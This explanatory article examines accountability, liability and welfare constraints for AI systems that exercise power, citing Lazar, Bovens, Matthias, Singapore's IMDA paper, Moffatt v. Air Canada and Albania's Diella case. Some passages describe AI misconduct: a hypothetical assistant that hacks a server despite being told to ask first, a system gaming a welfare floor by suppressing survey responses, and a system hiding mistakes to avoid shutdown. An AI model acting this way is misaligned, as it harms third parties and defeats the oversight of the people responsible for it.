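# Accountability for AI systems that hold economic and political power, and welfare measures as constraints on them

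## What it means for an AI system to hold power, and for someone to answer for it

Accountability for AI systems concerns who must explain, and who bears the consequences, when a computer system makes or shapes decisions that affect other people. Governments use such systems to sort visa applications, check welfare claims for fraud and allocate police patrols. Companies use them to price insurance, approve loans and rank what people see online. As organisations hand over more of this work, lawyers and political theorists ask which person or body answers for a machine's decision. Welfare economics, the study of how well off people are and how to compare different states of society, raises the question of whether a measure of human well-being can limit what the machine does.

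An AI system is software that draws inferences from data, generates text or images, or searches for the best way to reach a goal. Most current systems use machine learning, which means they learn patterns from large collections of examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The exact boundary between AI and other software has limited importance here. The philosopher Seth Lazar points out in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that a simple statistical formula raises many of the same political questions as a deep neural network, and that scholars described diffuse accountability in ordinary computing long before current AI systems existed.

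### Power over people

"Power" can mean an ability, as when a translation program gives a traveller the power to read a menu. It can also mean a relation, in which Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She might do this by hurting or rewarding him directly, changing his options, or influencing his beliefs and desires. Lazar concentrates on the relation, since theories of fair distribution can already deal with who gets which abilities. Power in this sense is the ability to determine what others may have, do or know. Lazar calls automated systems "automatic authorities" when someone exercises power through them, because the systems largely determine this for the people subject to them.

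A system that ranks applicants for public housing affects what people can have. An image generator that refuses to draw a celebrity's face affects what people can do, by removing the option rather than threatening a penalty as a law would. A search engine that orders the results for a question about vaccines affects what people know, and its engineers cannot avoid this influence by trying to be neutral, because some result has to come first.

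For Lazar, how much this power matters depends on its degree (how heavily it can affect someone), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same actor). Power can be high on one of these measures and low on another. A system that shifts each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one of them, yet it could decide the result in an evenly divided electorate. Lazar's example of concentration is COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Before such tools, an individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of the company behind COMPAS can now do so by preferring one definition of fairness to another.

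In each of these examples, a person or company could hold the power and use the software to exercise it. It is harder to say whether the software itself can hold power. On Lazar's rough test, software very likely holds power if it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under anybody else's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules fails the test, and the people who installed it hold the power. A system that learns its own behaviour and works too fast and at too large a scale for its operators to follow may pass. Lazar regards chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as pretty clear cases of software that holds power. This is disputable because the companies behind them can retrain or withdraw them, though it is uncertain how much control this gives the companies over any single conversation. The test does not require consciousness or moral agency,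 and a system that passes it may still be unable to answer for what it does.

### Advising, deciding and executing

A person or organisation can give an AI system different degrees of control over a decision. The system advises when a person considers its output and then decides, as when someone asks a chatbot which coffee machine to buy. It decides subject to approval when its choice takes effect only after a person accepts it, as when it draws up a fire station's shifts and the station manager signs the rota. It decides and executes when its choice takes effect without anyone approving it first, as when a bank's fraud system blocks a card at the till.

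Engineers have long used finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) follows earlier research in separating a system's freedom to gather information, to choose a decision and to carry it out. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort systems by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their "approver" has less to do than the fire-station manager, because the system consults an approver only when it gets stuck or meets a risk that someone specified beforehand. Many of its decisions therefore take effect without her approval.

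Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, is more useful for accountability. A very capable system has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a crude system can run unsupervised on a simple task. If they are right, an organisation cannot excuse itself by saying that the system became clever enough to take over, because somebody chose how much to delegate to it, even if competitors made the cautious choice expensive.

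Approval is the least stable of these arrangements. One practitioner in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted a human to validate any change to machinery settings, but practitioners there also described how hard it is to oversee every system and every decision. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where the person formally in charge lacks the authority to intervene. It also discusses automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output over one's own judgement. Its material on nominal responsibility is thin (three coded passages in the papers, three in the interviews), and these counts do not show how common the problem is. If the station manager has no time to read the rota or no right to reject it, the system both decides and executes,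 even if the procedure manual requires the manager's approval.

In late 2026, AI systems hold a good deal of narrow authority and very little general authority. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous systems, which it defines as performing all tasks without oversight or control, are not yet in operation. Power in Lazar's sense requires much less. A system that only checks for fraud can deprive a family of its income, and *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) mentions welfare programmes from Kentucky to Telangana, in India, in which error-prone systems falsely flagged fraud. Some schemes go further. The United Arab Emirates plans to delegate government work to AI systems, and a proposal in Delaware concerns companies run by an AI system. Albania has a "virtual minister", but its Constitutional Court held that the use of AI cannot transfer or replace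 public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Such schemes raise the worry of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace the human work on which these depend.

### Accountability as a relationship

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, which makes it hard to tell whether a given official or company is accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union's institutions, Bovens gives a narrower definition that can be checked: a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an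 auditor, a regulator, a company board or an electorate, and the same actor usually faces several, each with its own criteria.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) finds this structure in Magna Carta, the charter that English barons extracted from their king in 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number. Four of these could bring an offence before the king and claim redress, and if he gave none, the twenty-five could use soldiers to enforce the charter.

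Suppose a city's benefits office uses an AI system to screen housing claims. The system flags a part-time cleaner's claim as probable fraud, an official accepts that assessment, and the office rejects the claim. She appeals to a tribunal. Here the benefits office is the actor and the tribunal is the forum.

Bovens's account begins with information. The office has to tell the tribunal which records the system used, what in them triggered the mark and what the official checked, and it has to argue that the refusal was justified. A letter that states only the result does none of this. Machine learning makes this stage harder. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) explains that when developers leave the details of a rule to the system, the rule does not get the scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to rules they write themselves. The office may not be able to disclose the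 rule because nobody there knows it.

The tribunal then questions the office. It might ask whether the system mistakes irregular wages for hidden income, how often its flags are wrong, and whether this official has ever overruled one. If the office replies only that the system flagged the claim, it has described what happened but not explained whether the flag was justified.

Finally, consequences can follow. The tribunal can cancel the refusal and order back payment, an auditor may publish a damaging report, the city council may withdraw the system, and the head of the office may lose her post. Bovens includes informal consequences such as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually exposes problems and recommends changes, but leaves parliament to apply pressure. Kun adds a further step, updating the system, arguing that accountability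 exists to improve future conduct and that reward and punishment are only tools for doing so.

Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them distinguishes being called to account from volunteering information, and Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun also reports Lindberg's narrower view that only a sanction for failing to answer properly counts. By that standard, a benefits office that fully explained its mistake but never paid the cleaner would have been accountable. This seems too weak a standard for decisions made by machines, because a well-staffed developer can produce many pages of technical explanation.

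The need for consequences also keeps the AI system from standing in for the office. As Nguyen and colleagues note, nobody can sue it, imprison it or make it feel remorse. The city can switch it off, but the loss would fall on whoever relied on the system, not on the system itself.

### Blame, liability, transparency and control

An actor can owe an explanation without being at fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes answerability, the obligation to give one's reasons, from blameworthiness, which becomes an issue only if the person can neither justify nor excuse what she did. The head of the benefits office may therefore have to account for an error she could not have foreseen. Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, depends on what she knew and could control, and the tribunal may never need to decide it.

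Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it can exist without moral blame. It can also exist without accountability, as when an insurer settles the cleaner's claim on condition that nobody discusses it. A minister who resigns after a parliamentary inquiry but faces no lawsuit has been held accountable without being held liable.

Transparency is easy to confuse with accountability because the forums that hold an office to account depend on it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that citizens need to know at least that a government's AI systems exist and what they can do, and points to public registries in Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam. But Bovens's objection applies to registries too, because publishing an entry does not oblige any particular body to read it, question the office and judge the reply.

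Control is a wider category than accountability. It includes orders, budgets and rules set in advance, which don't require anyone to justify anything afterwards. A limit that a programmer writes into an AI system is control of this kind. The limit becomes part of accountability only when someone has to explain to a forum why the system broke it or why it was so lax.

### A welfare measure as report, objective or constraint

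A welfare measure is a number, or set of numbers, meant to show how well people's lives are going, such as average satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10. An organisation can use the same measure in quite different ways, as an invented example shows. The benefits office can choose strict, milder or generous screening. Strict screening costs 60 million a year and leaves claimants with an average satisfaction of 6.1, milder screening costs 80 million and leaves them at 6.6, and generous screening costs 100 million and leaves them at 6.9.

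If the measure is only a report, the system minimises cost, picks the strict version, and the office publishes the resulting 6.1. If the measure is the objective, meaning the quantity the system tries to increase, it picks the generous version. If the measure is a constraint, a limit the system must respect while it pursues something else, the choice depends on the limit. With a floor of 6.5, the system picks the milder version, which is the cheapest that meets it. If C(x) is the cost of a policy x and W(x) is measured well-being under that policy, the system's instruction is to minimise C(x) subject to W(x) ≥ 6.5.

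The uses also go wrong in different ways. Lazar observes that recommender systems, which choose what people see online, often optimise for a measurable feature that may be a poor proxy for what matters; optimising for user engagement has spread radicalising misinformation. A welfare measure used as an objective risks the same problem, because the system gains from every rise in the number, genuine or not. Under a constraint with a floor of 6.5, the system gains nothing from raising the number further, even if the improvement is real. It still gains by reaching 6.5 at the lowest cost, and discouraging unhappy claimants from answering the survey costs less than paying them. A measure that is only reported puts no pressure on the system, though it may put plenty on officials who fear bad publicity.

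### Why a forum needs a standard, and a standard needs a forum

Accountability and welfare measures come from separate literatures, but each supplies something the other lacks. Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, makes accountability depend on establishing facts, on normative standards for assessing conduct, and on the capability to sanction. In the cleaner's case, benefits law gives the tribunal its standard, and that works for one refusal. But Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that appeals procedures deal with single decisions, while the fault may lie in what a system does in aggregate. Ten thousand refusals might each survive an appeal and still leave the city's poorest tenants much worse off, and a forum that wanted to object would need some measure of how those tenants are doing. Kroll similarly distinguishes whether a system follows the rules set for it from whether they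 are the right rules. A welfare measure is one possible, though hardly neutral, way to answer the second question.

A welfare floor is also ineffective without a forum to enforce it. If average satisfaction falls below the floor to 6.2 and nobody can demand an explanation or suspend the system, the operator can ignore the constraint or edit it.

Even if the system always respected the floor, its power would still need further justification. Lazar argues that power over people must be justified by its purpose, by how it is exercised and by who holds it, and that good results address only the first of these. His example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Apple and Google chose a design for their phones that protected privacy but could not feed into health authorities' manual tracing. The companies may have weighed privacy against public health correctly, but Lazar objects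 that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. The same objection would apply to a developer that set the floor at 6.5 on a city's behalf.

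## Identifying who could be held responsible for an AI system's decision

The tribunal hearing the cleaner's appeal knows to question the benefits office first, because the office refused her claim. But an official accepted the screening system's fraud flag, and the office may have bought that system from a vendor, which may have built it on another company's model. Cancelling the refusal does not settle which of them deserves blame, or who should pay if the same fault affected ten thousand other claims.

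### What each candidate would need

Blame depends on knowledge and control, so it is simple to assign for ordinary machines. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a candle. If its owner uses it properly and burns her house down, she is responsible because she knew what candles do, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operator gains control of a machine through instructions, written or understood, from which she learns what to expect of it. Compensation, unlike blame, also requires that the responsible party be able to pay.

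Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asked more than twenty members of the country's legal community who might be liable when an AI system acts on its own. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), lists nine kinds of actor and what each can control.

The developer chooses the training data, designs and tests the model, and sets limits on what the model will do. The developer would be at fault only if it knew, or could have found out, that the model behaves dangerously in the kind of use that caused the harm, and it often cannot see that use. It can cut off customers who reach the model over the internet, but not those who have downloaded it. The largest developers could pay most claims, but a single claim might bankrupt a small firm that assembles a product from other companies' models and tools.

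The deployer decides what to use the system for, which records the system can read or delete, and when a person must approve its actions. It usually knows the people affected far better than the developer does, though it may know little about the model's training. A deployer such as a city or a bank can normally pay compensation or insure itself. It also needs to be able to check and stop the system in practice, but if it bought a finished product, it may have only the settings that the vendor offers.

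An official or employee supervising an AI system needs the time, information and authority to block a bad decision, or her responsibility is only nominal. She could rarely pay for a large loss herself, which is one reason the law often makes employers pay for harm their staff cause at work.

The official in the benefits office is also the user. In other cases, the user may be a member of the public who asks an assistant to book a restaurant. She controls her instructions and perhaps an approval button, but she cannot redesign the system and probably could not afford to compensate many victims. IMDA's group suggested judging her by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and questioned whether she should have to watch the system constantly. The cleaner has even less control because she neither runs nor uses the system.

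The AI system itself comes closest to having controlled the action, and it may have processed more of the relevant information than anyone else. But it owns nothing, so a forum could not usefully fine it and would have to find some other consequence that mattered to it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that learning machines break the rule about candles. His argument runs as follows:

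1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires her to be able to foresee its behaviour.
2. Some machines change their own rules while people are using them, by learning from what happens.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee everything such a machine will do, or correct it in time.
4. Therefore, for some of the harm these machines cause, it is unfair to hold anybody responsible.

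One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since installation. The mistake was also not an ordinary flaw, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to deal with the responsibility gap.

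The second premise fits today's chat assistants poorly, because a model mostly stays unchanged after release until its developers replace it. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that gaps occur even with systems that do not learn, and that opacity and complexity also make systems hard to predict.

The first premise is more vulnerable, because it leaves open what a person has to foresee. Matthias requires them to foresee the system's particular behaviour. He writes that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against error, and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But people are often held responsible for statistical risks. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible even though he couldn't predict which child would step into the road. The law of negligence,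 which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. IMDA gives the example of a firm whose trading system steals from other users' accounts. The firm may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading system might lose people money. This argument is weaker for more general systems, because they may cause types of harm that nobody expected.

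### Replies that do not depend on predicting the machine

Whoever decides to deploy an AI system can be held responsible for what it does. Even Matthias allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. Some members of IMDA's group went further, arguing that people who build and deploy these systems know they do unexpected things and so might be knowingly accepting that risk. This argument works well for reckless deployment, but less well for a hospital that tests a diagnostic system for a year, finds it better than the doctors available, and uses it until it misses a tumour. If deploying the system was the right decision, the bad outcome does not make the hospital blameworthy.

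Responsibility can also come with a role, as it does for the head of the benefits office. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a company had to answer for its chatbot in much the same way. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket, travel, and apply for the reduction within 90 days. A page linked in the same reply showed that this was wrong, and the airline refused a refund.

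Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The well-known claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal's summary of this argument. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

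The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal decided the case without it. The strength of responsibility by role is that the company answers for what it tells its customers, whatever produced the words. The decision is weak support for broader conclusions. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it important because it reaffirms a well-established principle, while the law academic Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never produced, and a better-prepared company might have done better.

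Strict liability goes further than the tribunal did, because it makes someone pay without any finding of carelessness. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the owner of a burst reservoir had to pay for flooding a neighbouring mine. Matthias's argument has little force against such a rule, since it can be fair to make someone pay because she chose a dangerous activity, profited from it or could insure against it. He says early on that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which undermines his argument here because his first premise is plausible as a claim about blame but false as a claim about payment.

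However, a compensation scheme could work well while other problems of responsibility got worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's problem a gap in culpability and distinguish it from three other gaps. A doctor may be unable to explain to her patient a diagnosis she took from an opaque system. Citizens may be unable to get reasons from a public agency when the people who understand its software work for a contractor. Engineers may not see preventing harm as their job.

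Matthias's conclusion holds only to the extent that sometimes nobody deserves blame, which was already true of ordinary accidents. He describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Learning machines may make such cases common, and the people harmed may be less willing than a space agency to accept their losses.

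### Many hands and moral crumple zones

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. Unlike in Matthias's lift example, where nobody has enough control, the people involved may have plenty of control in total, but each person's share is too small to justify much blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a partly automated car, whose behaviour depends on the driver, the carmaker, two or more software suppliers, other drivers whose data the system uses, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. After a crash, each may truthfully say that they could not have prevented it.

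IMDA distinguishes two difficulties in assigning responsibility. A court may not know how to divide the blame even when it has all the facts, and it may never get the facts, because finding them costs too much or because companies guard their code as a trade secret. Careless language also makes it harder to see who is responsible. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a failure "autonomous behaviour" seems to explain it but hides the people involved. If a system deletes a company's live database, for example, the phrase hides whoever gave it permission to delete data.

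When blame is hard to divide, it tends to fall on the person most directly involved. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it. In the cleaner's case, the person most likely to be blamed is the official who accepted the flag. To check whether she was at fault, the tribunal could ask whether a careful colleague with the same screen and the same ten minutes would have decided differently. If not, punishing her won't protect the next claimant from the same decision.

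Contracts can leave consumers bearing the risk of an AI system's actions. Each company in the supply chain warns that the system may act unexpectedly and passes the risk on, until it reaches a user who clicked "accept" and cannot pass it further.

### An assistant that breaks into a server

IMDA's group tested the law on an invented case. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times column by the technology chief of Singapore's GovTech agency, retells it as though it had happened. In the case, Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer by clicking and typing. Y's terms state that the assistant may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for its actions. With every new task, Alice tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

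Her details are in a document on a cloud company's server, which is down for maintenance. The assistant hacks into the server to get them. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves. The assistant's written reasoning shows that it judged the break-in to be something it should ask Alice about. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

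Suppose the victims sue for negligence. Alice had taken more precautions than most people would. The company that supplied the browser tool can say that the tool worked properly. The model's developer and Company Y could perhaps have tested more, or warned users more precisely, but nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable for a product that can do almost anything on a screen. The victims must also show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, and Company Y had no dealings with them. Contracts don't help the victims, because outsiders generally cannot enforce them.

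Foreseeability and causation are also problems. Hacking is very different from booking a class. The written reasoning suggests that better instructions from Alice would have made no difference, but such records do not reliably show what produced an action. The group accepted that everybody might have taken reasonable care and the break-in might still have happened. Under a fault-based rule, the victims would then bear the loss. This is a legal version of Matthias's gap, and it is hard to defend because the victims gained nothing from the assistant, while Y made money by selling it.

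The group also considered strict liability. The developer, Y and any deployer could share liability, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them, which could then recover the others' shares. Some members objected that careful firms would be in the same position as careless ones. This seems overstated. Both would pay after an accident, but a firm whose tests prevent accidents would pay less often. These members also objected that companies would face unlimited claims. This objection is more serious, but capping the amount, or restricting the rule to high-risk uses or consumer products, would partly address it.

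A majority of the group thought existing common law could deal with many cases, though claimants would struggle to prove them. Employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta took part but did not represent their companies' positions, and the paper makes no specific policy recommendations. Singapore's government has not settled the matter either. In January 2026, the responsible minister said it was "too early" to say how to assign liability for the system's own errors (The Business Times, *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*). In November, the government was still working on safeguards (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). Two days later, two state agencies warned users that they may be liable for what their assistants do, depending on the circumstances (EconoTimes, *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act*, 2026).

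### What developers owe at present

The European Union has moved further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and IMDA notes that it imposes liability for damage from defects in AI systems that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but the claim still depends on whether the system was defective. An assistant that ignores an instruction to ask before acting looks defective, but it is harder to say this of a diagnostic system that makes mistakes at exactly the rate its maker advertised.

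Medsker and Virmani report that the EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Each member state's own law therefore still largely governs claims based on fault.

In the United States, who can be held liable depends largely on whether a court treats the system as a product or a service. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that anyone harmed by a defective product can claim against any firm in its supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. A service provider is liable only if it failed to use reasonable care. The principal (the party that delegated the task) may then be liable too, either for choosing or supervising the provider badly or simply because the provider was acting within the scope of its job.

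Software has features of both products and services, and Gabison and Xian think that AI systems become more like services as they become more autonomous. This would shift some liability from developers to deployers. The main argument against this shift, which they also give, is that users are badly placed to notice a defect and often cannot repair it, so the developer can prevent the accident more cheaply. American law has not resolved this, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

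### Could the system itself answer?

An AI system can explain its decisions, as Alice's assistant did without being asked, but it is harder to sanction one effectively. Sanctions on people deter misconduct, compensate victims and express blame. A sanction on an AI system would have to do at least one of these to be worth imposing.

A threat deters only someone who expects to lose something and changes their behaviour to avoid the loss. Developers can change what a system does later by penalising bad outputs in training, but this is closer to adjusting a car's brakes than to fining its driver. Gabison and Xian observe that a principal who wants to use incentives must either understand what "motivates" the system or assume that it responds as a human would. If a system did act to avoid being switched off, the threat could backfire, because hiding a mistake might protect the system just as effectively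 as avoiding one.

Compensation is easier to arrange. The law could require an insurance policy or a fund in the system's name. The money would still come from people, and owners might put a small sum into the fund to protect themselves from larger claims.

When people suffer a serious wrong, they look for someone who deserves punishment, but a machine cannot deserve it and its makers may not either. The philosopher John Danaher named this problem the "retribution gap" in 2016. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite his warning that the gap may increase the desire for a scapegoat, which is how an official ends up as a moral crumple zone. Whether the gap is a loss in itself depends on what punishment is for. Someone who values punishment only because it prevents harm can get the same benefit from charging the companies involved, so they would not consider the gap a loss.

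There is still a modest case for giving AI systems legal duties. Courts often look for the intention behind a machine's action in the instructions someone gave it, but this fails when the machine departs from them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch led a trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority of the Singapore court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but nobody who worked on Alice's assistant had thought about her cloud company's server. If the law forbade the assistant itself to enter a computer without permission, a court could find that the assistant had broken the law and order Y to pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing.

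Strict liability would reach the same result in this case. A duty on the system would matter more when the assistant acts lawfully but someone still loses money, as when it buys the last ticket to a concert, because Y would then owe nothing. Such a duty would not require the system to own property or bring lawsuits. Proposals for "electronic personhood" go further, and some American states have banned AI personhood. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that such reforms may underestimate the need for people to remain morally responsible.

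### Questions for locating responsibility

A forum with a harmful decision in front of it could ask the following questions, in this order:

1. Which organisation made the decision, or chose to let a system make it? That organisation owes the first explanation, whatever happened inside the software.
2. Who controlled the part that went wrong, whether that was the model, the tools, the permissions or the instructions?
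3. What did each of them know about this type of harm, or have reason to find out, and did they take reasonable care?
4. If a person approved the decision, did she have the time, information and authority to stop it? If not, who designed her job?
5. If nobody was careless, does the law make someone pay anyway? If it does not, who profited from the system and could have insured against the loss?
6. Who is able to change the system, and to which body must they report that they have done so?

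## Assigning responsibility when a government delegates decisions to AI

A government can name in law the office responsible for an AI system before the system does anything. Albania tried this in September 2025, when it gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Edi Rama prime minister, and his decree of 15 September appointed the rest of the cabinet. Both decrees made Rama responsible for the creation and functioning of the "virtual minister". According to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*, Diella's task was to oversee public procurement, which is how public bodies buy goods, works and services.

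### What Albania delegated

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people use e-Albania, the government's website for documents and services. Rama said that, as minister, it would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025).

His explanation on the website of the Albanian Government (2025) is narrower. He said corruption enters a tender at two points. First, officials can write the terms to favour one firm, as in a tunnel contract from before 2013 that required experience with musical systems. He said Diella would make this impossible. Second, corruption can enter through the mass of documents that companies submit, which he said would become public.

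If Diella only flags the clause about musical systems, an official still decides whether to strike it out and can explain the decision. If Diella awards the contract, the losing bidder needs to know how it compared the bids, and perhaps no official can tell him. The decrees cover only creation and functioning, so they are consistent with either role.

Under the decree, parliament at least knew whom to question. *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that when Diella "addressed" the Assembly that month, Rama gave it his own speaking time on the ground that the decree had placed it among his responsibilities. The speech included a complaint that people had called Diella unconstitutional and that this was hurtful. Members who wanted to know how the system would score a bid still had to ask Rama.

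### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) manages e-Albania and many of the state's other computer systems. Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime are investigating whether AKSHI's tenders were rigged. They are looking at 19 procurement procedures with a total budget of about €59 million, according to Newsit.gr's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026).

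The prosecutors accuse the agency's former director and her deputy of helping to favour certain companies through unlawful criteria. They accuse two other suspects of intimidating rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* values the assets seized from five people at €40 million. In September 2026 a court placed the head of the intelligence service under house arrest in a related inquiry. One of the main suspects denies the accusations through his lawyer.

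The allegations bear on Rama's argument, though they don't show that anyone tampered with Diella. He says the system would catch unlawful criteria. But intimidation happens outside the tender documents, and software that reads only those documents would record just the withdrawn appeal. The people who maintain such a system can also change what it looks for. If the allegations are true, AKSHI, which runs the anti-corruption software, was itself corrupt, so an outside body has to check Diella.

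### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister responsibilities with no basis in the constitution or in law. The Court dismissed their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November, almost fourteen months after the first decree.

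The Court held that it could not examine on this request whether the appointment was constitutional. The notice printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) explains why three powers that the constitution gives the Court did not apply.

The Court can review normative acts, meaning general rules, but the disputed passages concerned one person, the prime minister. It can also settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but only a body with a stake in the dispute can bring one, and the 39 members had not shown that anyone had taken a power belonging to them. The Court can also check whether the holder of a constitutional office is eligible, but it found that Diella held no such office.

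This last step is somewhat circular, because the opposition complained that a machine cannot be a minister and the Court answered that the rules on who can be a minister do not apply to a machine. The passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) describe Diella as a program that is not a natural person, has no independent rights and lacks the staff structure, property and legal responsibility of a ministry. On that view, "minister" was only a label. The answer is legally tidy, but it leaves a government free to use the label as long as the label confers nothing.

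Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the Court to examine the merits, and argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that they also argued that calling Diella a minister conflicted with the law on how the state administration works, and so was not merely a political choice or a matter of image.

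Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had said too much, because the individual character of the decrees was enough to decide the case. According to Radio Nacional (2026), he warned that by ruling on grounds the members of parliament had not raised, the Court might make it harder for anyone to raise them later.

The majority's more general remarks will probably matter most outside Albania. The majority said that public powers come from the constitution and the law, and that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace them. The body or official to whom the law gives a power remains responsible for anything done through an AI system, and cannot use the technology as an excuse to avoid that responsibility. The Court also required that public use of AI have a clear and foreseeable legal basis, human and institutional oversight, data protection,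 safeguards against discrimination, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data.

The Court never reached the merits, so it did not apply these principles to Diella, and applying them would not have been simple. Suppose a road builder loses a municipal tender because Diella wrongly marked the company's documents as incomplete. By the Court's principle, the municipality is responsible for the award, since the law gives it the power to buy roads. Under the decrees, Rama is responsible for the functioning of the system. The builder can challenge the municipality, but if the same fault affected two hundred other tenders, no municipality can fix it. Responsibility for a single decision and responsibility for the system may belong to different offices, so a government has to name both offices.

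The Court's principle is also limited because it identifies whom a forum should question but cannot ensure that the official named by law is able to answer. A mayor who signs whatever Diella recommends has only nominal responsibility.

### The United Arab Emirates plan

Albania's experiment covers one function of government, but in April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to run half of its federal sectors, services and operations on agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps) within two years. In 2025 it had announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member. Ministers still make the decisions when an AI system only advises them, but a system that runs a service makes many decisions that no minister sees.

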